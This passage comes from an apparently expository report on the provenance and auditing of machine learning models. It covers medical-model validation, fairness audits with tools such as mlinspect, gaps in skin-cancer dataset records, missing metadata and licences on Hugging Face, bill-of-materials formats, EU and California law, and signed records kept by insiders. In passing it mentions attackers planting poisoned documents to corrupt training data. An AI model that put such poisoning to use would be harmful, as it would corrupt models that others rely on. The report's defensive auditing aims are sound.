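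The time needed to test a medical model depends on its task. A hospital can test a model for diagnosing COVID-19 within days, because it already has scans from adults with and without the disease. Testing a model that predicts strokes over the next five years takes much longer. If 2% of people have a stroke in that time, researchers have to enrol 5,000 people and wait five years to observe 100 strokes. Meanwhile, anyone can put the model in a phone app. An auditor who asks where the training data came from could object on the first day.

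*Prediction models for incident stroke in the community* reviews 80 models and finds that external validation is also rare. Only two models had enough results to combine. The review measures performance with the c-statistic, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a person who goes on to have a stroke than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one of the two models, the c-statistic fell from 0.714 to 0.667 when the reviewers left out the groups used to develop the model and the studies at high risk of bias. Missing records can make external validation impossible. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* finds that poor reporting often prevents it, and that it is sometimes unclear which measurements the final model uses.

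Researchers can test a stroke model without waiting years for strokes to occur by applying it to people whom an existing study has already followed. This works only because the study documented who those people were and how their strokes were identified. If the validation data are another table of unknown origin, a good result is no more informative than the original score. In brain imaging, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that many groups in the 213 studies it covers combined public datasets, sometimes for external validation. Kaggle collections were the most common source, and 16 studies did not report which dataset they had used.

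An auditor who can check the history of only one dataset should therefore probably choose the validation data. That history alone can't rule out overlap with the training data, because the auditor would also need to know which patients were in the training set. A hospital can avoid this problem by waiting until the developer has finished training and then enrolling patients who have never had a scan before. The auditor then needs only the dates when training ended and enrollment began, and evidence that nobody changed the model in between.

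## How records help explain unfair results

A model can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about one group of people than another. An auditor needs the model's outputs, the true outcomes and each person's group to measure the difference, and also needs the history of the data to explain it. A model may do badly on a group because few of its members were ever in the dataset, because a cleaning step removed them, or because their labels were wrong.

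### Measuring the difference

Suppose a hospital has trained a model to flag patients at risk of serious complications. Write G for a patient's group, Y = 1 for a patient who goes on to have complications, and Ŷ = 1 for a patient the model flags. The false negative rate is the share of patients with complications whom the model missed:

FNR(g) = P(Ŷ = 0 | G = g, Y = 1)

The false positive rate is the share of patients without complications whom it flagged anyway:

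FPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 0)

In a test on new patients, the model missed 20 of the 200 people in group A who had complications and 15 of the 50 in group B. Its false negative rates are therefore 10% and 30%, so it fails equality of opportunity, which requires them to be equal. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few patients in group B, because the 95% confidence intervals (about 7% to 15% for group A and 19% to 44% for group B) do not overlap.

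The hospital now knows that it has a problem, but not what to change.

### A cleaning step that removes one group faster

The training data began as 1,000 patient records, 300 of them from group B. An analyst dropped every row without a recorded income, which removed 10% of group A and 40% of group B.

| Point in the process | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records as loaded | 700 | 300 | 30.0% |
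| After dropping rows without an income | 630 | 180 | 22.2% |

The final table shows that group B makes up 22.2% of the patients, but it would look the same if the hospital had enrolled only 180 patients from group B and 630 others, or if the analyst had excluded a district where many group B patients live. The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital that enrolled too few people has to find more, whereas this one already has another 120 records from group B and can put them back.

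A record of the step doesn't explain why incomes were missing more often in group B. Perhaps one clinic used a form with no field for income. The record also doesn't prove that the lost rows caused the higher error rate, since going from 300 examples to 180 might affect the error rate a lot or hardly at all. To find out, the hospital would have to restore the rows, retrain the model and measure the error rates again.

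Restoring the rows requires handling the missing incomes, and filling gaps can introduce its own bias. One common method replaces each missing value with the most frequent value in the column. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2021) point out in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* that using this method on a column for race might put every patient of unknown race in the largest group.

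### Tools that count groups at each step

Their paper introduced mlinspect, a tool that looks for steps like the hospital's filter. It runs an analyst's existing Python code, identifies operations such as joins and filters, and arranges them in a graph. It then compares each group's share of the data before and after an operation and warns the analyst about large changes. Developers often remove a column such as race or age early, so mlinspect can keep a separate record of each row's group until the end.

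The paper lists six possible problems in a short program that prepares health data. One is how the program fills gaps in the race column. Another is a join that could lose patients who have no clinical history on file. The program also discards patients' age group and then filters by county, although some counties may have older populations than others. It uses race as an input to the model, which may be illegal. Finally, it converts surnames to numbers with a ready-made list that may not include rare non-Western names.

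*mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates its tool on a filter that selects records by county. County is correlated with race in the example data, so the filter changes the balance of racial groups. The tool highlights the filter and the code responsible, and the user can fix the problem by adding another county to the filter.

*Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (2022) reports a small trial of the tool mlinspect with six experienced users, whom the researchers recruited through their own contacts. The researchers gave them two programs with faults for mlinspect to find, and all six completed both tasks within half an hour. Nobody attempted the tasks without the tool, so we can't tell from the trial how much it helped. On tables with a million rows, operations monitored by the faster version of mlinspect took between 1.08 and 4.3 times as long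 as they did without monitoring.

The threshold for a warning matters a great deal. The paper's example uses a fall of 30% relative to the group's previous share. In the hospital's data, the relative change is

(22.2 − 30.0) / 30.0 = −26%

so mlinspect would give no warning at that setting. A second step that removed the same proportions would leave 567 patients in group A and 108 in group B. Group B's share would then be 16%, a further fall of 28%, and there would still be no warning. The trial's participants asked for a way to catch such gradual losses. Another of the tool's checks compares how likely each group's rows are to disappear, which would make the difference between 10% and 40% obvious. An auditor who sees a report without warnings should therefore ask which checks the developer ran and at what thresholds.

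The researchers planted the faults in the first program themselves, so the trial doesn't show how common such faults are. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) examined real programs and measured how individual preparation steps affected fairness. It concluded that these steps can introduce bias and identified alternatives that reduce it.

A later tool, mlwhatif, helps find the cause of an unfair result. It creates variants of a program, for example with a different cleaning step, runs them all and compares their accuracy or fairness (Grafberger, 2024, *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*). It saves time by reusing results that the variants share. The hospital could use it to compare dropping the rows with filling in the incomes. Grafberger also plans "shadow pipelines", hidden variants that would run while an analyst works and suggest improvements.

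These tools depend on recognising the operations in the code. The mlinspect prototype covers two popular Python libraries. It also needs data that shows which group each row belongs to. A hospital's table may have a column for that, but a collection of web pages usually doesn't.

### When nobody recorded the group

Medical datasets often lack this information too. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the public collections that developers use to train models for diagnosing skin cancer. The 21 freely available datasets contained 106,950 images. About three quarters of the images came with the patient's age and sex, but only 1.3% came with ethnicity and 2.1% with skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest).

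Three datasets gave skin types, either for each image or for the collection as a whole. They contained 2,436 images, of which ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI. One image is too few to estimate an error rate for type VI skin. Country of origin could serve as a crude substitute for skin type, but seven of the 21 datasets didn't report even that. The 21 datasets were still much better documented than the Kaggle tables.

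Missing group information causes different problems in test data and training data. If skin type wasn't recorded for the test images, an auditor can't measure whether the model does worse on dark skin. If it's missing only for the training images, the auditor can measure the difference but can't tell whether a shortage of dark-skinned patients in the training data might explain it.

Researchers who have been able to compare a model's performance across patient groups have found large differences. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that leading models trained mostly on fair skin performed significantly worse on darker skin. A model trained mainly on images of East Asian patients also did poorly on White Americans.

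Newer reviews have found similar gaps. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* identified 54 datasets in 132 publications and found that they rarely reported skin type. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway*, drew on 37 earlier reviews and counted 35 public datasets, only three of which had skin-tone annotations. They searched for reviews in November 2024, so their count may miss recent datasets. Even when researchers had more varied images, they did not always compare results across skin types. One of the earlier reviews found 22 studies in which people with skin of colour made up at least 10% of the training data, and none reported accuracy by skin type.

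Researchers can sometimes add the missing information later. For the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset, researchers assigned skin types by hand to images from existing medical atlases. Lighting and camera settings can make skin look lighter or darker in a photograph, so the record should make clear that these labels came from photographs, not from examining the patients.

*A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* describes more thorough records, which include each patient's skin tone, age and sex, the site of the lesion, the type of image, the diagnosis and how doctors confirmed it.

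The other entries matter because skin tone alone may not explain a difference. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* discusses research on how lesions look under a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. It warns that apparent differences between skin tones may come from pigmentation, the mix of lesions, their place on the body, how the images were taken or how patients were chosen. Most existing studies are too poorly documented to tell these causes apart.

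### What the labels stood for

An error rate compares a model's answers with labels, so an auditor needs to know how the labels were produced even to measure a difference between groups properly. Wen and colleagues found that diagnoses in the skin datasets had been established in different ways, including laboratory examination of tissue, agreement between reviewers and use of the diagnosis printed in an atlas. Five of the 21 datasets had no description of the method. Laboratory examination had confirmed the diagnosis for 69% of the images of cancers, but only 20% of all images.

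Some of that gap is reasonable, since doctors don't usually cut out a mole that looks harmless. But it means that a "benign" label may be a doctor's opinion. If doctors miss more cancers on dark skin, a model that misses the same cancers will appear correct.

The instructions given to labellers can hide a difference completely. Imagine that the contractor in the discharge-letter example had to mark a letter "urgent follow-up" if the hospital had reached the patient by phone within a week. Two language groups each contain 100 patients who needed urgent follow-up, and the hospital reached 95 in one group and 70 in the other. A model that learns the contractor's labels perfectly would give these results:

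| | First language group | Second language group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who needed urgent follow-up | 100 | 100 |
| Patients labelled urgent | 95 | 70 |
| False negative rate according to the labels | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate according to patients' needs | 5% | 30% |

An auditor with only the letters, labels and model outputs would find no difference between the groups. The labelling instructions would show that the label stood for a successful phone call.

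The health program in the first mlinspect paper contains a less obvious example. It counts a patient as having frequent complications if they have more than 1.2 times the average number for their age group. An 80-year-old with five complications would not qualify if the average for that age is five, but a 30-year-old with two would qualify if the average is one. This rule is sensible for finding people who are unusually ill for their age, but not for deciding who most needs a nurse. A tool that compares group shares wouldn't detect this problem, which isn't among the six the paper lists. To find it, someone has to read that line of code and know what the hospital wanted.

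A record of who assigned each label can also help. If one team labelled all the letters from one clinic and misunderstood a local abbreviation, their mistakes would mostly affect that clinic's patients. With that record, an auditor could have a second team relabel a sample from each clinic and compare the results.

### Warning people who already use a model

People often discover these problems only after others have built models on the data. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, designed a system to warn the users of those models. It works like this:

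1. The publisher of a dataset signs a credential, which is a list of claims about the data, for example that the publisher obtained it ethically. The credential includes the dataset's hash.
2. The publisher of a model signs a bill of materials that lists the datasets used and the people who worked on the model.
3. A doctor or other user opens a web page about the model, possibly by scanning a code.
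4. The web page's software retrieves the bill of materials, checks the signature and requests the current credential for each dataset.
5. If a dataset's publisher has revoked its credential, perhaps because the data turned out to be biased, the page alerts the user.

The dataset's publisher doesn't need to know who has used the data, because each user's software checks for warnings. A warning can also reach users of a model whose publisher has stopped updating its records.

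Barclay and colleagues built a prototype and connected it to a demonstration model trained on census income data. They used some simulated information about the data and contributors, and had not yet tested the system with doctors or other outside users. They acknowledge that the system is useful only to people who trust the publisher.

This system would also miss the hospital's filter, because a bill of materials leaves out processing steps and there was nothing wrong with the original 1,000 records.

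Revoking a dataset's credential casts doubt on every model trained on it, including models that may be fair. A dataset with few older patients may be unsuitable for one model and fine for another, and a developer may already have corrected for the shortage. Unnecessary alarm can also do harm. Barclay and colleagues cite a case in South Africa in which uncertainty about compliance with a new data protection law led to the suspension of essential services, including the distribution of medicines for chronic conditions. Publishers would do better to give a reason when they revoke a credential, so that users can test their model on the affected group before deciding whether to stop using it.

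### Privacy and the choice of measure

A list of people's race, health or skin colour can be used against them, even if its purpose was to check for discrimination. Toreini and colleagues note that making a system easier to audit usually reduces privacy, and that attempts to address discrimination can unexpectedly expose private information.

Developers can reduce the risk by storing counts for each step instead of each person's group. The counts for the hospital's data are enough to expose the filter without identifying anyone. But counts can identify people when groups are small. If a record shows that a filter removed the only patient with type VI skin from a named clinic, staff there may know who it was. Auditors also can't use counts by race to check later for unfairness related to disability. For that, somebody has to keep the detailed records, perhaps an independent body that runs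 auditors' queries without releasing the data.

Even perfectly documented and handled data can produce an unfair model. A clinic could document every image, confirm every diagnosis in a laboratory and drop no rows, and still produce a model that fails on dark skin because nearly all the clinic's patients are pale. Testing is therefore still necessary, and *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends that researchers report false positive and false negative rates for every skin type, if the data allow it.

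Even with good records and thorough tests, people can disagree about what is fair. Imagine that the hospital restores the missing rows and retrains its model, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 8% | 20% |

Group A's rates have not changed. In group B, the model now misses far fewer patients who need help but raises many more false alarms about those who don't. Whether this is fairer depends partly on how much harm a missed complication does compared with an unnecessary appointment, a value judgement that no provenance record can settle. But a record can show who chose the measure and when, so an auditor can check whether the hospital chose it before seeing the results or picked the one that made the model look better.

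## Why records are scattered across organisations

In most of the examples so far, whoever needed a record could get it, but real histories are often spread over several organisations. The discharge-letter model involves a hospital, a contractor, a publisher, a software firm and a clinic. A history is fragmented if nobody can piece all of it together from the records they can reach, however good some of those records are.

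### Four ways to lose a record

Suppose the software firm has sold its model to the clinic, and the clinic's auditor wants to know whether the 400 letters the firm dropped were mostly about patients over 80. The auditor could fail to find out for any of four reasons.

The firm may never have made a record. An engineer deleted the letters in a spreadsheet, wrote nothing down and has since left.

The firm may also keep a good record but not share it. Its contract with the hospital may forbid disclosing anything about the letters, or its lawyers may see no advantage in sharing the record.

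The firm might also send a record that the clinic's audit software can't read. The deletion is a line of free text in the firm's experiment log, but the software accepts only bills of materials with a separate field for each dataset. A person could read one such log, but probably not the logs of 300 models.

Finally, both sides may have readable records that nobody can match, because the firm's log calls the model "triage-final-3" and the clinic bought it as "NurseAlert 2.1". *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), a paper on auditing data that organisations share, points out that forward and backward queries work only if the provenance contains no errors. A name that leads to the wrong model is one such error.

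These problems need different remedies. A common format would let the clinic's software read the firm's log, but it wouldn't supply a note the engineer never wrote. Even if a law made the firm hand over its log, the clinic might still not know which model the log describes.

### How much is missing

Most of the measurements come from Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.9 million models by July 2026. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models named a parent and over 60% had no documentation. By those figures, more than 70% had no documented parent, though Bin Adil and Aamir cite the 60% figure for that share.

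A later count gave nearly the same result. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked each model's tags for a parent model, then three other places where publishers sometimes name one. On 3 February 2026, they found a valid link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%.

Some of the other 71% have no parent model to name because their developers trained them from scratch, but nobody knows how many. Reinforcement learning is one of the larger categories on the site, and many of those models are probably small exercises that have no parent either.

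Information about training data is scarcer still. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata, according to Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*. Popular models do better. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. These are some of the results:

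| Field in the bill of materials | Models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Known technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |

The average bill of materials scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. This score is inflated because 20 of the points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every file had. Other fields may understate what publishers disclosed. The tool found no entry for "intended use" in any of the 97,940 models, probably because it didn't search the right places. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

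*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers tend to fill in the metadata fields that software needs and leave others empty. In ordinary software, a package manager installs a program's dependencies from a list, so a developer who omits one soon notices. Hugging Face has no equivalent for a model's parents or licence. More than half of the 317,133 language models in the study lacked a licence, and more than half didn't state how the developer had derived the model from its parent. But nearly all had a configuration file, because the software that loads a model usually needs one.

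Classifiers predicted the missing entries from the settings named in the configuration file and the model's tags. With the predictions filled in, the number of chains that could be traced from step to step rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time for a model's type and 91% for its task. That is accurate enough to help an auditor decide where to look, but a prediction that a model was fine-tuned is weaker evidence than a developer's log of the fine-tuning, and it leaves out the data.

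### Checking the licences

Dataset licences show how well a simple fact is preserved as a dataset is passed on, although they have little to do with whether a model is secure, safe or fair. The creator states the licence once, everyone downstream is supposed to keep it, and researchers can check whether they did.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine learning researchers, audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, describe the procedure:

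1. The team gathered every licence listed for a dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in its paper and in the collection that contained it.
2. An annotator looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, since a licence for the accompanying code doesn't cover the data.
3. The annotator recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if there was none.
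4. The team sorted the licences by permitted use, going by the strictest if a dataset had several.

GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the audit, 31% still had none. The auditors also judged that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Often, someone had applied the code's licence to the data.

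The results for Hugging Face show what this means for a developer who relies on the labels. The site listed 462 of the datasets as available for commercial use:

| What the audit found | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 |
| No licence for the data | 164 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 |

The audit therefore confirmed only 38% of the "commercial" labels. The overall error rate of 27% includes 217 datasets that had no label on Hugging Face but for which the team found a restrictive licence. These count as errors only if a missing label is read as permission. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat data without a licence as free to use, depending on the country and how much risk they accept, but Jewitt and colleagues argue that the owner of unlicensed data keeps all rights. An auditor has to choose one of these rules before counting errors.

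The initiative has since studied speech and video as well as text, in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), and worked with Hugging Face on a history of model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Because these figures count downloads, the fall may reflect people moving to models from more secretive developers rather than individual developers becoming more secretive.

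*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) follows permissive licences from datasets to models and on to applications. These licences allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. The study found that 27.59% of models trained on a dataset with a proper notice kept it, and that 5.75% of applications using a model with such a notice kept it.

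The study's researchers also had trouble identifying datasets by name. Publishers had listed 12,514 different dataset names, many of them incomplete, such as a dataset's name without the organisation that made it. The researchers could match 10,193 of these to a real dataset, but not the other 19%.

### What happens over several handovers

Gaps add up along a chain. Suppose developers document 40% of links, and whether they document one link has no bearing on the next. The chance that a chain of three links is fully documented is

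0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4%. With six links it is about 0.4%.

Real links are not independent, and the same 40% can give very different results:

| How the documented links are spread | Three-link chains with no gap |
|---|---|
| Independently | 6.4% |
| All in the same chains | 40% |
| Never more than two in one chain | 0% |

Documented links are likely to cluster, partly because a publisher that documents one part of its work carefully tends to document the rest carefully too. Among the models Erfan and colleagues examined, 65% of those that linked to a research paper also named their datasets, compared with 35% of those that didn't. One organisation may also be responsible for several links in a row, as when it trains a base model and then fine-tunes it.

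Good documentation by one organisation doesn't seem to lead to good documentation by the next, though, at least when application developers build on someone else's model. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. The application had a licence in 75% of chains where the model had one, and in 80% of chains where the model had none.

Most of the licensing gaps also trace back to a few popular datasets. In the same study, 62.3% of chains passed through at least one artefact without a licence. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had been trained on data without one. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, had no declared licence and reached 1,709 applications through the models trained on it.

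This is partly good news, because filling in one entry for ImageNet-1K repairs a link in all of those chains. The better plan is to start with the most widely used datasets rather than spread the effort evenly, as an average such as 40% would suggest. But the study covers only models that declare their training data, so it doesn't show whether the other 93% handle licences better or worse.

### Why organisations keep records to themselves

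Some of these gaps are carelessness, but a well-run company may also decide that it's better off without a record, or without sharing one.

The most familiar reason is trade secrecy. A developer may have spent millions of dollars finding out which mix of data works best, and a full provenance record would reveal that mix. The names of the datasets are usually less valuable than the proportions and the filtering, so a company can often disclose the names and withhold the rest, but an auditor looking for a biased filter needs the withheld details.

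Legal exposure is a stronger deterrent. The Books3 collection contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under a permissive licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026, as Jewitt and colleagues recount. A developer's own list of datasets could be evidence in such a case. According to Mahari and colleagues, developers have stopped acknowledging where their data came from because of copyright scrutiny and the effort of attributing so many sources.

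A similar problem affects distillation. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and the 2023 audit found that these terms applied to about 12% of the licences it recorded. A developer who writes "trained on answers from an OpenAI model" may be documenting a breach of contract. Whether the terms bind someone who got the answers from a third party is disputed, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against disclosure. Yet because of subliminal learning, a safety auditor might need to know which model produced the training data.

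Sharing records that contain personal data can be unlawful even when everyone is willing. The hospital may let the software firm read its discharge letters but not pass a list of them to the clinic. The firm could often answer the auditor's question without a list. For example, the number of dropped letters in each age group would show whether most were about patients over 80.

Finally, the organisation that pays for a record is often not the one that benefits. Suppose a thorough record costs the firm €20,000 to make and would save each of ten clinics that buy the model €5,000 on its audit. The clinics would save €50,000 in total, but the firm gets none of that unless it can raise its price, and no single clinic would pay €20,000 to save €5,000. If the firm added €3,000 to each sale, everyone would be better off. This works only if the clinics can tell a thorough record from a poor one before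 they buy, and a record with a missing entry can look complete, as the example of Birch and its forgotten forum posts showed.

### Formats for passing records on

Several groups have designed formats that let one organisation's software read records written by another's. The two main standards for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, were designed for ordinary software and now have extensions for AI. The other formats put more emphasis on signatures and on the links between artefacts.

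| Format | What the recipient gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX and CycloneDX | A list of components, with licences and hashes | The sender leaves fields empty |
| TAIBOM | Signed links from data and code, through the weights, to the running system | One company in the chain doesn't use it |
| CoSAI's model signing | A signed list of file hashes, with room for claims about inputs and test results | The sender signs a false claim |
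| C2PA's Content Credentials | A signed list of "ingredients", such as a base model and fine-tuning data | Two senders describe the same model differently |

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) designed *TAIBOM* because they thought existing formats were too loose. A TAIBOM record of a trained system points to the exact training code and the exact package of datasets, and the weights point back to the configuration that produced them. Each item has a signed hash. If someone finds a flaw in a software library, users can follow the links to every model trained with it.

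The paper proposing TAIBOM compares it with SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks and concludes that TAIBOM does better on all of them. This comparison is based on reading the specifications, with no trial by outside users. The paper also says that SPDX has no proper way to represent what a dataset was for. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, sees the standards as further along, describing the AI extensions of both SPDX and CycloneDX as covering models, datasets, configurations and provenance. He adds that listing a system's components in a bill of materials doesn't establish that the system meets its requirements.

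Adding fields to a format doesn't give anyone a reason to fill them in, so better vocabulary may not be what is most needed. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a check of more than 381,000 Python packages. Only 24% declared a licence in the form SPDX requires, and 23% had no licence information at all, although developers have had standard licence names for years.

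*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that a producer hash every file in a model and sign the whole list of hashes, because a model usually consists of many files and separate signatures are easy to mix up. The producer can also sign other claims, such as what process and inputs it used to make the model. A company that fine-tunes the model then adds its own signed claims to those it received. The signature shows who made each claim, so customers who catch a producer making a false one can stop trusting that producer.

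The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is better known for labels that show how a photograph or video was made. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same method to models. It treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, each with an address and a hash.

The guidance also shows how a shared format can still produce mismatched records. Many developers fine-tune by training a small add-on called an adapter, which works only with its base model. C2PA lets them describe the adapter either as a fine-tuned model with the base model as its ingredient, or as one of two models working together. Both descriptions are correct, but a program that counts models would get one from the first and two from the second.

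None of these formats requires a company to show everything to everyone. With selective disclosure, the firm could commit to its whole record when it sells the model and reveal parts of it later:

1. The firm divides the record into entries, adds a long random number to each, and hashes the results.
2. It combines the hashes into one short value and gives that value to the clinic.
3. When the auditor asks about the dropped letters, the firm reveals that one entry, its random number and the few other hashes needed for the calculation.
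4. The auditor recomputes the short value and checks that it matches.

The random numbers stop the clinic from guessing the entry by hashing "dropped 399 letters", then "dropped 400 letters", until something matches. This method helps with trade secrets, because the firm can answer one question without revealing its recipe. It doesn't help if the firm left the deletion out of the record or refuses to reveal the entry.

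### What a shared identifier can fix

If the firm and the clinic both record the hash of the model's files, they can identify it as the same model even though one calls it "triage-final-3" and the other "NurseAlert 2.1". CoSAI suggests computing a single hash from the signed list of files, so that every document about a model can refer to it by the same short value. Hashing datasets in the same way would have prevented many of the 2,321 unmatched names that Jewitt and colleagues encountered.

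The hash identifies one exact set of files, but people often have broader questions. If the clinic's supplier compresses the model to run on cheaper computers, the hash changes, so someone still has to record which model the compressed one came from.

Developers of large models often publish several releases, and other people customise each of them. If a fine-tuned model's record names only "the base model", an auditor can't tell which release it came from. C2PA recommends that developers also give a record to each version saved during training, listing the previous version and the training data as its ingredients. An auditor can then trace two releases back to the last version they share. If the developer finds out that poisoned data entered the training run after that point, they need to withdraw only the release trained on it.

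A perfect system of identifiers would lead the auditor to the right model and dataset, but the engineer's note would still be missing, so the question about patients over 80 would remain unanswered.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that a model's history be passed on with it from one company to the next. It has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models.

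High-risk uses include recruitment, credit decisions and law enforcement. The provider of such a system must document where its training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned, and must keep that documentation for ten years. The system must also log events automatically while it runs. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

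These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The law firm Cobalt explains that the technical standards and official guidelines that companies need for compliance are still unfinished. It also advises clients that keeping up documentation between model providers, system providers and users is continuing work.

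The duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025. Developers must tell companies that build on their models the type and provenance of the training data, among other things. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Developers of openly released models must publish this summary too, but they only have to give companies the other information if the model poses a systemic risk.

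The public summary is much less detailed than most audits would need. In the official template, companies list only the largest 10% of the web domains they collected data from, measured by amount of content, and small companies can give a shorter list. A forum where an attacker planted 250 poisoned documents could easily be too small to appear.

Fine-tuning is another gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training on 8,600 discharge letters would take a tiny fraction of that. The software firm would therefore have duties only if its product counted as high-risk, and the developers of most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face probably have none of these duties.

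California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post only a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers fine-tuning that materially changes what a system can do, but it wouldn't apply to the clinic's assistant, which sorts letters and doesn't generate content.

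Official guidance on bills of materials was first written for ordinary software. The US government's 2021 list of minimum contents has seven items: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its dependencies, the bill's author and its date. A 2025 draft from the US cybersecurity agency CISA would add others, including a hash and a licence. A company could fill in every item on either list for a model without saying what the model was trained on.

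### Whether disclosure does harm

Some developers say that publishing more would make their models less secure, which is plausible in some cases. An attacker who learns that a developer relies heavily on a certain forum knows where to post poisoned text, and an attacker with a list of exact software versions can look up their known flaws. But a list of data sources published after training can only help someone poison the next model. Much of the information is also easy to guess, since nearly every developer of language models uses Wikipedia and large web crawls.

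The defenders lose more from secrecy. After an attack, other developers need the forum's name to find out whether they used the same posts. The risk from disclosure also depends on who receives the information. An auditor bound by confidentiality can see the exact software versions without publishing them.

The competition argument for withholding records is harder to dismiss. The AI company xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. A company that publishes its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret is at a disadvantage, and the more honest it is about doubtful data, the more lawsuits it risks. A rule that applies to everyone removes much of the disadvantage, but companies would still be tempted to record less.

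Missing records also harm competition. Mahari and colleagues point out that cautious developers avoid valuable datasets because they can't tell whether a blank licence field means no licence exists. A large company can pay lawyers to find out or afford to take the risk, but a small one often can't do either.

Most of this is an argument against publishing full records, but an auditor doesn't need them to be public. The clinic could ask for a clause in its purchase contract that requires the firm to keep a record of every deletion and let the clinic's auditor read it in confidence. Ideally, the clinic would ask before it pays and before the engineer opens the spreadsheet.

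## Why records kept by insiders are hard to trust

Suppose the clinic gets its contract clause and the firm hands over a record of every deletion. The people who wrote the record are insiders, meaning they have legitimate access to the artefacts, the records or the signing keys. They know best what happened to the letters, but they may also have the most reason to hide it if something went wrong.

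### Four properties of a trustworthy record

People who call a record trustworthy may mean that nobody has altered it, that they know who wrote it, that it leaves nothing out, or that its statements are true. A record can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the firm's record contains this entry, signed with an engineer's key: "3 March: removed 400 blank scans." Each property can fail separately:

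| What happened | Property that fails | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager later changed "400" to "40" | Unaltered | Yes |
| A colleague wrote the entry in the engineer's name | Known author | Yes, unless the colleague had the engineer's key |
| The engineer removed another 50 letters and didn't record it | Nothing left out | No |
| The 400 letters were about patients over 80 | True | No |

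A signature secures only the first two properties, and only while the key is safe. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a system for recording what AI agents do, acknowledges that anyone who holds a signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. In a test, the system's verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering, but it can only detect changes made after signing.

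An engineer who signed a false entry can claim that somebody stole the signing key. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) is a system for working out who or what caused an accident involving several AI agents. Du and Chen assume that nobody ever steals a key, because otherwise a signature wouldn't show who acted.

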